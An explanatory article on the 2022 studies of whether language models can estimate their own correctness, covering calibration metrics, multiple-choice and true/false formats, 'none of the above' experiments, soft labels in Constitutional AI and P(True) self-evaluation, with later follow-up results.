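# Whether language models know what they know: the self-evaluation and calibration studies of 2022

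## The 2022 studies, their models and their measures

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so a reader cannot tell from the prose which to trust. In 2022 two groups of researchers tested whether such a model could reliably estimate how likely it is to be right. Their tests asked models to pick the right option from a list, to judge whether a given answer was true, and to predict whether they could answer a given question.

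In May 2022, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of the University of Oxford and Jacob Hilton of the AI company OpenAI published the first of these studies, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" after each answer. In July, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger set of experiments from Anthropic, another AI company, which tested its own models on all three questions.

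The Anthropic group named two estimates that a model can make. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "probability that I know", is a model's prediction, made before anyone has proposed an answer, that it will answer the question correctly. P(True) concerns a fact about the world, even when the model itself proposed the answer, while P(IK) concerns the model's own ability, which differs from one model to the next.

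### Where a model's probabilities come from

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If zₖ is the score of token k, its probability is

p(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own probabilities. A higher T flattens them, until at very high values every token is equally likely; a lower T sharpens them, until nearly all the probability sits on the top token. To produce an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sampling at temperature 1 means picking each token as often as its probability dictates, so the same question, asked ten times, may bring several different answers. Kadavath and colleagues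 mostly sampled in this way. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 take the most probable token at every step, which yields one fixed answer per question.

Multiplying the token probabilities of an answer gives the probability of its exact wording, not of the claim it makes, so the result is an imperfect measure of the model's confidence. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a question describes someone who has practised for months for a driving exam and asks what the person is like. The model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04, but when the researchers reworded that option as "dedicated", the probability was 0.94. One could add up the probabilities of every paraphrase, but Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can list them all for a complicated claim. The 2022 experiments avoid the problem by having the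 model produce the letter of an option, a verdict of true or false, or a confidence written out in words.

Many of the results depend on the prompt, the text given to the model before it answers. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the question, twenty of them if it is "20-shot". Anthropic's researchers drew these examples at random from the test they were running. For BIG Bench the examples came from the same subtask, and for MMLU they could come from any subject. A good few-shot score therefore shows that the model did well after being given similar questions with their answers.

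A base model is trained only to predict text. The assistants that most people use have had further training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe Anthropic's version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. Those asking for help picked the more helpful reply, and those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices, then trained the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scored highly. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models. They ran one quick experiment on RLHF models, which looked badly calibrated until they raised the temperature.

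### The models and the tasks

Anthropic's series consists of four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each roughly four times the size of the one before. They have the same architecture and training recipe as the models of Bai and colleagues, but were pretrained on 850 billion tokens of text instead of 400 billion. About a tenth of that text was computer code, and none of the four had extra training on Python. The researchers left out smaller models because they did badly on many of the tests. Because all four were trained with the same recipe, differences between them are most likely due to size, but four models from one laboratory are limited evidence of a trend.

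Lin and colleagues used only the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They had tried smaller models, but found them so weak at arithmetic that giving 0% confidence on every question would have produced reasonable calibration.

Some of Anthropic's tests are multiple-choice. BIG Bench is a collaborative collection of more than 150 very diverse tasks, and the group used all the multiple-choice ones. MMLU has exam-like questions in 57 categories. TruthfulQA is somewhat adversarial because it measures how often models repeat falsehoods that people believe. LogiQA tests reading comprehension that requires logical reasoning, and QuALITY consists of questions about long passages.

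The group was more interested in tests where the model has to come up with the answer:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question, such as where the intercostal muscles are (between the ribs) |
| LAMBADA | Fill in a missing word that only the wider passage makes clear, such as the name of a caller introduced some lines earlier |
| Arithmetic | Solve generated problems, from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596 |
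| GSM8k | Solve a word problem in mathematics, writing out the reasoning |
| HumanEval | Write a Python function from a description |
| Python function synthesis | Complete a function taken from a real project on GitHub, given the file up to that point |

Each dataset needs a rule for what counts as correct, and the rules are crude in places. On TriviaQA a program compares strings, so the researchers put ten examples in the prompt, largely to keep the answers in the expected form. On GSM8k only the final number counts, whatever the reasoning before it. The Python answers have to pass tests. Anthropic built the GitHub set because HumanEval is small. It took functions for which passing tests covered at least half the lines, which gave it 6,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

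Lin and colleagues wrote their own test, CalibratedMath, which has 21 kinds of arithmetic task. Some have one right answer ("What is 952 − 55?") and some have many ("Name any prime number below 208"). Most come in several levels, set by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written, and some levels are predictably harder for GPT-3 than others. If all the questions were equally hard, a model could be well calibrated by giving the same confidence every time. Arithmetic also makes it harder to do well by copying human expressions of confidence. GPT-3 outscored most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7, so a model that copied them would misjudge its own accuracy.

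### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the frequencies: of the answers it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. Formally,

P(answer is correct | stated probability = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this for every p, since a model may never state exactly the same probability twice. Researchers therefore sort the predictions by confidence and cut them into bins. For bin i, let xᵢ be the average confidence and yᵢ the fraction that turned out correct. A calibration chart plots y against x, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. With N bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

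ECE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps first, so that one large gap counts for more than several small ones:

RMS = √[ (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² ]

For example, a model's answers might fall into three equal bins with average confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, in which 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 of the answers are right. The gaps are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The ECE is their mean, 0.10, and the RMS calibration error is the square root of their mean square, about 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and slightly underconfident in the third, but neither measure shows whether a gap comes from overconfidence or underconfidence.

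The Brier score needs no bins. For n predictions with stated probabilities pⱼ and outcomes cⱼ, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pⱼ − cⱼ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If every prediction in a bin has confidence x and a fraction y of them are right, the average squared error in that bin is (x − y)² + y(1 − y). The first term is a calibration error. The second remains even when confidence exactly matches accuracy, and it shrinks only if the model sorts its answers into bins that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. In the example, the two parts come to about 0.012 and 0.216, so poor sorting accounts for almost all of the Brier score of 0.23.

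AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the sorting alone:

AUROC = P(score of a random correct case > score of a random incorrect case)

with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every confidence leaves the AUROC where it was.

A forecaster who says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0, because confidence matches accuracy. The AUROC is 0.5, because every answer ties with every other. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to believe. The table compares this forecaster with the three-bin model and two more invented cases. One is an overconfident model that is right 60% of the time and says 99%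 for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one. The other is a model that is right 2% of the time and always says 2%.

| | Accuracy | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bin model | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Always says 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Boaster | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Hopeless model | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

A model can have any one of calibration, accuracy and discrimination (the power to tell right answers from wrong ones) without the others. The boaster has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, but anyone who learned to read its "90%" as "wrong" could rely on it completely. The hopeless model has by far the best Brier score. Kadavath and colleagues warn of a similar effect on HumanEval, GSM8k and arithmetic, where their smaller models get low Brier scores because nearly all their answers are wrong,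 so a P(True) close to zero throughout is enough. They therefore also report each model's accuracy on the answers to which it gives a P(True) above 0.5, alongside its accuracy on all answers.

Values from different papers are only roughly comparable because the papers calculate them differently. Anthropic always uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Its charts for multiple-choice tests include the probability of every option, right or wrong, but its ECE uses only the option the model ranks highest, so the ECE can't be read from the charts. The researchers used only the top option to match other work, and say that this gives a larger ECE than counting all the options would. Lin and colleagues call the Brier score "mean squared error" and an ECE with equally filled bins "mean absolute deviation", and report both as percentages. Jiang and colleagues compute ECE over all the candidate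 answers.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three weaknesses of ECE: it depends on the choice of bins, it is statistically biased, and a model can push it towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy, as the 60% forecaster does. Merging the three bins in the example above gives an average confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.62, so the ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.07 although no prediction has changed. The bias arises because chance produces gaps even when a model is perfectly calibrated. With ten bins of 100 answers each, all with confidence near 50%, the average gap would be about 0.04. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If a model states 90% confidence on 100 history questions and 100 law questions, and gets all of the history and 80 of the law questions right, the gap is zero. The Brier score is less vulnerable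 to the constant forecast because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

### What earlier measurements had found

Concern about overconfident networks predates language models of this kind. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested image and document classifiers and typically found an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. This surprised them, since a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no classification. Larger networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. On one standard image set, a five-layer network had an ECE of about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for a 110-layer network. The researchers explained that late in training, a network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising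 its confidence, and a network with more capacity can raise it further. Dividing all the scores by one temperature, chosen on separate data, took very little computation and reduced the large network's ECE to 0.013 without changing its answers.

Pretrained language models did not quite fit this pattern. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa (about 110 million parameters each) further on three language tasks. On questions like those in the training data, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027 without correction. On different kinds of question (out of distribution), it rose to between 0.036 and 0.126. The sharpest change came on a harder set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, written to exploit pretrained models' weaknesses. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% to 42%, and its ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.119. A temperature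 fitted on the original questions hardly helped there.

Jiang and colleagues asked whether models that generate their answers, as those in the 2022 studies do, are well calibrated, and called their result "a relatively emphatic no". They tested T5, BART and GPT-2. A 3-billion-parameter version of T5 with extra training in question answering got 44% of the MMLU questions right, more than the largest GPT-3, but its ECE was 0.22, and most of its confidences lay close to 0 or 1. Further training that made the model compare the candidate answers cut the ECE to 0.14, and adjusting the temperature then cut it to 0.075, with accuracy almost unchanged. An 11-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.175 before these changes. Size therefore seemed to improve calibration in language models, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had seen with images. Jiang and colleagues suggested that language models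 have so much training text that extra capacity goes into modelling the text and remembering facts, whereas image classifiers are limited by small training sets.

The MMLU paper had reported GPT-3's calibration on its questions, which Lin and colleagues summarize as fairly poor, with or without worked examples in the prompt. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) compared the doubt or confidence in chatbots' wording with how often they were right, and found a poor match. The researchers could still predict quite accurately whether a reply would be correct, and using that prediction to steer the wording greatly improved the match. Kadavath and colleagues call this perhaps the work most similar to their own. The result implies that a model can carry usable information about its errors without expressing it in words,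 and both 2022 studies tried to elicit such information.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic write that good calibration in question answering had typically required adjusting the predictions. Desai and Durrett's results on familiar questions are a partial exception, though their models had been trained on the task they were tested on. *Scaling Language Models* (December 2021) reports that Gopher, a large language model built by DeepMind, was well calibrated in a brief check on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. The Anthropic researchers say that this result led them to try a variety of multiple-choice formats. They settled on one that Gopher's developers had used, in which the model reads lettered options before it answers.

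## Calibration on multiple-choice and true/false questions

### Letters in place of wording

A model's measured calibration on multiple-choice questions depends on the layout of the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues got good calibration with a prompt that gives the question, then the options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, then the word "Answer:". The model replies with only a label, and the probability it assigns to each label is its confidence in that option. Calibration was poorer with BIG Bench's default layout, which lists the options without letters, each after the word "choice:", and requires the model to write out its chosen option in full.

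Written-out answers bring back the problem of paraphrases, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" make the same claim but have separate probabilities. Suppose a model is 80% sure of Washington and 20% sure of Jefferson. If it spreads the 80% evenly over four ways of naming Washington but would name Jefferson in only one way, the strings "George Washington" and "Thomas Jefferson" each get 20%. Rescaling the two scores to add up to 1 gives 50% each, so the model looks undecided even though it favours Washington by four to one. If the model answers with a letter instead, the whole 80% can go to one label, because the letter stands for the claim however it is worded.

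Kadavath and colleagues call it crucial to show the model the options before it chooses, and would not expect calibrated answers otherwise. Their comparison with BIG Bench's layout doesn't test this, because that layout also shows the options. The two layouts differ in whether the model answers with a letter or writes out the option. The researchers expect letters to make calibration easier because each option then corresponds to a single token, whereas the score of a written-out option is a product of several token probabilities.

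### What the 2022 tests found

The largest models were well calibrated across the whole range of BIG Bench tasks when the answer options were lettered. Calibration was usually good zero-shot and better with five worked examples in the prompt, and it almost always improved with model size. The large models were also well calibrated on MMLU, QuALITY, LogiQA (which is hard for language models) and TruthfulQA (which is somewhat adversarial). The researchers did not see larger models do worse on TruthfulQA in this format. They show these results as curves, without numerical values for the calibration error.

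The researchers also compared calibration error with accuracy for every BIG Bench task, after rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They found no noticeable correlation. Larger models are both more accurate and better calibrated, but a trend across models need not hold across tasks. The lack of correlation counts against the idea that models look calibrated only on easy tasks.

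Good calibration on a hard task isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge, since a model can be calibrated by giving each of four options 25%. The open model GPT Neo 2.7B comes close to this. In measurements from 2025, it got 24% of MMLU questions right, about what guessing would achieve, with an ECE of only 0.04. This may also explain some of the good calibration on LogiQA. Errors on different tasks may also cancel out in the single curve for all of BIG Bench. The appendix to the Anthropic study plots several large tasks separately, and calibration on them was fairly bad.

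### How much the prompt still matters

Later work on open models supports the main result for base models, and also shows that small details of the test can change the measured ECE. Many tokenizers have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front of it. When a prompt ends in "Answer:", the experimenter has to choose which token's probability to read, and published studies differ. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both choices on MMLU with 15 models. Reading the letter with its space raised accuracy on every model and lowered the ECE of most.

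With the better choice, several base models were very well calibrated without any worked examples. The ECE was 0.005 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 0.007 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Larger models were better calibrated within the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, but Llama 3.1 70B had a higher ECE (0.012) than Llama 3.1 8B, so the 2022 trend is harder to see when errors are this small. Models trained further as assistants were often much worse. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.017 as a base model and 0.20 after such training.

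The table shows how other changes to the prompt affected Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy is for the letter read with its space.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy | ECE, letter alone | ECE, letter with space |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Labels in parentheses | 0.642 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Numbers instead of letters | 0.622 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Options in other orders (average) | 0.634 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
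| Options before the question | 0.480 | 0.068 | 0.027 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.701 | 0.064 | 0.038 |

Five worked examples lowered the ECE from 0.005 to 0.004. The 2022 result also showed an improvement, but here there was little error left to reduce. Putting the options before the question clearly worsened both accuracy and calibration. Reasoning before the answer made the model more accurate but worse calibrated.

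Reordering the options barely changed the average ECE, but it can change individual answers. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the options of each question so that every option appeared once under every letter, and counted how often a model's choice changed. More accurate models changed their answers far less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). Within a test, the changes fell mostly on questions where the two leading options had nearly equal probabilities in the original order. The gap between those probabilities separated unstable questions from stable ones with a median AUROC of 0.85. This is some support for reading option probabilities as confidence, but a stable answer can still be wrong, since a model may pick the same wrong option in every order.

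Part of the probability a model gives to an answer letter may come from a bias toward the letter itself. One correction is to divide each letter's probability by an estimate of that bias. Another is to run each question again with the options reversed and multiply each option's two probabilities. Ok and colleagues found that the second method removed about a third of the unstable answers, partly by making the model choose the same wrong option consistently. They measured choices and accuracy, so their results do not show whether either correction would improve calibration.

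Lettered options seem to make calibration less sensitive to the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measures how far calibration results shift when the wording around the answer changes. With free-form answers, the average shift on its ECE-based measure was about 0.28. With lettered options, it was 0.071 across five models and two datasets, and 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B, which accounted for most of the shift. The comparison somewhat favours lettered options because their prompts differed less from each other.

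Almost all of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers need next-token scores that companies do not provide for their proprietary models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the 2022 trend with model size continues up to the largest current models.

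### Choosing the best option and judging each one

Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can answer a multiple-choice question about the first US president with good calibration just by comparing the options and finding Washington more likely than Obama or Jackson. They were more interested in whether a model can judge an option on its own. It would need this ability to notice that none of the listed answers is right, or to check a single answer without alternatives.

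In the first test, the researchers replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above". In the example, this removes the option "Michael Jackson", and Washington is still right. If the last option was the right answer, "none of the above" becomes right. This should happen on about a quarter of MMLU questions if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Accuracy dropped sharply, and calibration on the new option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely. The researchers found this particularly surprising because the prompt included five worked examples, and raising the number to twenty did not help.

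In the second test, the model saw a question with one proposed answer, without the competing options, and had to say whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability it put on "(A)". The researchers made two items from each multiple-choice question, one with the right answer and one with a wrong option picked at random. On BIG Bench the 52B model was quite well calibrated in this format, and accuracy and calibration again improved with model size. However, the 52B model was overconfident near the extremes. It was wrong too often when it rated an answer almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and those are the ratings a user would be most tempted to accept without checking.

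The result also depends on exactly half of the proposed answers in the test being true. If 80% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.8 are true in such a test, a true answer is four times as likely as a false one to get that score. If only one proposed answer in four is true, as when someone gives the model each option of a four-option question in turn, the odds that an answer with that score is true fall to 4 × 1/3, and only 57% of such answers are true. This assumes that the model gives an answer the same score whatever the mix of true and false answers. That should hold zero-shot, since the model sees one item at a time, but worked examples could show it how often the answer is "True".

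The two tests don't show why the model had trouble with "none of the above". It may have been able to judge options independently and had trouble only with the phrase itself. Its judgements may also have been calibrated but not sharp enough. If only one answer can be right, the probability of "none of the above" should be 1 minus the sum of the other options' probabilities. A model that gave each of three wrong options a P(True) of 0.05 would have 0.85 left for it. A weaker model might give each wrong option 0.3 and still be calibrated, which leaves only 0.1 for "none of the above" even when it is correct. The 52B model could also have judged single answers well but failed to combine three judgements into one choice. Kadavath and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. They say only that the models "seem to be confused" by the option, and they went on to use the true/false format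 when they had models judge their own answers.

A calibrated probability for option (B) is conditional on the list containing a right answer. If the list may not contain one, it is safer to ask about each answer separately and adjust somewhat for how many of the answers are likely to be true.

### When the right answer is missing

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from questions that became ambiguous when an option was replaced. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this problem, but thought the change sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) disagree in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. One of their example questions asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus", but if "none of the above" replaces it, "an embryo" becomes a defensible choice. They used GPT-4 to identify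 questions that would still work after the change, and it accepted about 73% in science and mathematics but only about half in the social sciences. These labels are rough, since they matched human judgement on 72% of a sample of 200.

Models still struggled with "none of the above" after the questions were filtered. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on the remaining questions. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer in every question, average accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.350. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 0.908 to 0.657. When it replaced a wrong option instead, the average fell only to 0.674. The loss was smallest in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is listed, and largest in subjects like business ethics, where it has to compare the options.

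More worrying for calibration, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.487, but the average probability it gave its chosen option fell by only 0.03. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured accuracy after step-by-step reasoning and confidence without it. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) finds the same with models that answer questions about videos. They gave "none of the above" a probability near zero and were nearly as confident in a wrong option as they had been when the right one was available.

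People share some of this difficulty. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the right answer. Such questions are harder for anyone who answers by elimination, and *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) argues that models answer this way (MCQA is multiple-choice question answering). Even with worked examples in which "none of the above" was correct, all the models tested except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose that option less than half the time when they should have, and GPT-4o failed in more than 31% of cases.

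*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) measures how much models gain from eliminating wrong options. The study took several questions about the same passage, merged all their options into one list, and had the model match each question with its answer. A model that recognizes the right answer should lose nothing, but one that relies on ruling out a few poor options now also faces plausible answers to the other questions. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 0.955 to 0.923, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 0.704 to 0.467. Strong models therefore get less of their score from elimination than weak ones do, which suggests that independent judgement improves with capability.

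The newest models handle a missing answer better, though not reliably. Eltahir and colleagues removed the right answer from some QuALITY questions and included "none of these" as an option on every question. The models answered without extended reasoning. When no right answer was left, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a wrong one 10% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B did so 56% of the time. The 52B model's bias in 2022 was one-sided, but the two strongest models in this study also made the opposite mistake more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "none of these" on 18% of the questions that did have a right answer, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so on 27%.

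In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) address the possibility that a model picks a wrong option because it never knew the answer. They used only mathematics questions that the model had answered correctly on every earlier run, and removed the right option from each. They told the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid, and that it would lose a point for a wrong choice. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10% of these questions, Gemini 3.0 Flash on 9% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%. Without the explicit warning that there might be no valid option, Gemini 3.0 Flash did so on 31%. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

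Mathematics gives more favourable results, as it did for Tam and colleagues. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 13% in mathematics. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports an even wider range. When all the options were random and plainly irrelevant, models chose "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases. On questions from ECtHR, a set of legal cases, they did so in only 7% to 37% of cases when the wrong options came from the original question. The difficulty of the wrong options evidently matters a great deal, and in the 2022 true/false test they were picked at random.

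Training on questions with a "none of the above" option helps overall, but it can lead a model to make more mistakes when that option is wrong. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions where the option was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. With the better of two training methods, accuracy rose from 0.285 to 0.577 when the option was right and fell from 0.641 to 0.547 when it was wrong. The average of the two rose from 0.463 to 0.562, so the model had learned more than just to choose the option more often.

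### Calibrated labels in Constitutional AI

Within months, Anthropic was using option probabilities to train other models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described how to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. To judge harmlessness, the researchers replaced the crowdworkers who compare replies in ordinary RLHF with a "feedback model", usually a base model. They gave this model a conversation, two candidate replies marked (A) and (B), and a principle, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They then rescaled the probabilities of (A) and (B) to add up to 1 and trained a preference model on them. They made 182,831 comparisons this way, each with one of 16 principles chosen at random.

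The feedback model uses option probabilities to compare two replies, without having to classify either one as harmless on its own. The multiple-choice results support this use of option probabilities better than any other. On a set of difficult comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated.

The researchers tried hard labels, which record only the winner as 1 or 0, and soft labels, which keep the probability. If the feedback model gives (A) a 70% probability, a preference model trained on soft labels learns to predict 70%. If that 70% is calibrated, about three in ten such comparisons should go the other way, but training on hard labels would make the preference model certain about all ten. Soft labels gave much better results, and the researchers suspected that this was because the labels were fairly well calibrated, citing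 the July study. They described the gain as qualitative, gave no figures for it, and did not test their explanation, for example by deliberately miscalibrating the labels.

The researchers also had a feedback model reason step by step before choosing between replies, which made large models noticeably better at identifying the better one. The reasoning usually stated which reply to prefer, so the model then gave that reply's letter a probability close to 1. These probabilities were not well calibrated, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% improved them further, so the researchers used the narrower range.

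When nearly every probability starts close to 0 or 1, limiting them to 40–60% turns nearly every label into 40% or 60%. The preference model then learns which reply won but almost nothing about how clear the choice was. The researchers could have recovered graded probabilities by averaging several samples of the reasoning. Averaging five samples gave them a small gain when they tested how well models pick the better reply.

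The step-by-step labels also came from a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning. RLHF models tend towards overconfidence, so the reasoning may not account for all of the extreme probabilities. It seems to account for some of them, because Llama 3.1 8B is a base model, and its ECE on MMLU still rose from 0.005 to 0.038 in the 2025 measurements when it reasoned before answering.

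## P(True): judging an answer the model has just given

In the true/false tests, the model judged answers that people had written. Kadavath and colleagues then used the same format to have the model judge answers it had just produced, which is closer to what a user needs when deciding whether to believe a reply.

### The procedure

The basic version has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a question, such as who the first president of the United States was, and sample an answer at temperature 1.
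2. They write a new prompt that repeats the question and gives the sample as the "Proposed Answer", for example "George Washington was the first president."
3. The prompt ends with the same choice as before between (A) True and (B) False, and the probability of "(A)" is P(True).

In the improved version, the researchers sample five answers, show the model all five as "brainstormed ideas", and then ask whether one of them is true. Their example asks for the third US president. The ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the model must judge James Monroe. The right verdict is (B) False, and the list gives a reason to doubt Monroe, since Jefferson comes up more often. Kadavath and colleagues compare this to self-consistency, in which a program samples many answers and picks the most common one, but here the model has to weigh the samples itself.

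The prompt also contains worked examples. The researchers either took twenty from the test they were running, which requires sampled answers that have already been graded, or used a fixed prompt with six examples about arithmetic, trivia and filling in blanks. They sometimes call results with the fixed prompt "zero-shot", meaning that none of its examples comes from the test. The fixed prompt was the first one they tried, and they did not optimize it.

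In three of the six examples, the verdict is "True" and the proposed answer appears three times among the five ideas (37 as the answer to 33 + 4, for instance). In the other three, the verdict is "False" and the proposed answer appears only once. A model could therefore learn from this prompt to judge an answer by whether it matches most of the ideas, without examining the answer itself.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

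With the fixed prompt, the 52B model gave noticeably higher P(True) to right answers than to wrong ones, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Typical values were close to 50%, and almost all the arithmetic answers got more than 50%. Adding twenty examples from the test itself to the prompt made the probabilities reasonably well calibrated but improved the AUROC much less.

A likely reason is that the twenty examples show the model how often its answers on that test are right. If it has been rating them too highly, it can lower all its probabilities, which improves calibration but not the AUROC. The fixed prompt has three true answers and three false ones, which suggests an accuracy of 50% whatever the test.

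Showing the model five samples helped considerably on arithmetic, LAMBADA and TriviaQA, where answers are short, and much less on HumanEval and GSM8k. Part of the reason may be that the model can judge an answer by whether most of the samples agree with it, which is easier to see when answers are short. Two programs rarely match word for word, even if they do the same thing, so the model would have to work out whether they agree. Combining five samples with twenty examples gave the best Brier score on every test, but the fixed prompt seemed better at picking out correct answers on HumanEval and GSM8k.

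The most practical measure is conditional accuracy, the accuracy among answers with a P(True) above 0.5. It was well above the accuracy of all answers, and the gap grew with model size. A user could keep only the answers above this threshold, although conditional accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers that would discard.

### Does verification improve faster than generation?

Kadavath and colleagues took the growing gap as a sign that, as models get larger, they improve more at judging answers than at producing them. However, the gap also depends on how often the model is right in the first place. Suppose three models are equally good judges, and each gives a P(True) above 0.5 to 70% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Their conditional accuracies would still be very different:

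| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy when P(True) is above 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| 80% | 93% | 13 points |

The gap grows by 12 points between the first two rows with no improvement in judgement. This matters for the 2022 results because the smaller models got almost every question wrong on arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval, so they started near the top of the table. The Brier score is no better as evidence on these tests, because the smaller models score well just by rejecting every answer. Their calibration curves look good for the same reason.

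A cross-size experiment gives better evidence because it uses AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of right answers. Models of each size judged their own samples and samples from models of other sizes. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging, and larger models were better judges. Larger models therefore had a harder task when judging their own samples, but AUROC on this task still rose with model size.

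This supports the claim that verification improves with size, but not that it improves faster than generation, because there is no common scale for comparing an AUROC with a rate of correct answers. Larger models may also be better judges simply because they know more answers. A model that knows Jefferson was the third president can reject Monroe by answering the question itself and comparing the two answers.

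A model can sometimes check an answer that it could not have found. For example, it is easier to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find the factors of 8,633. Kadavath and colleagues appeal to the intuition that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. That intuition fits problems like this better than trivia questions.

### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

A model samples an answer only if it gives that answer some probability, so its mistakes tend to look plausible to it. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such answers may lie close to the model's decision boundary, the line between what it would accept and reject. By contrast, a wrong option in a multiple-choice test can be something the model would never have produced, such as Michael Jackson as the first president.

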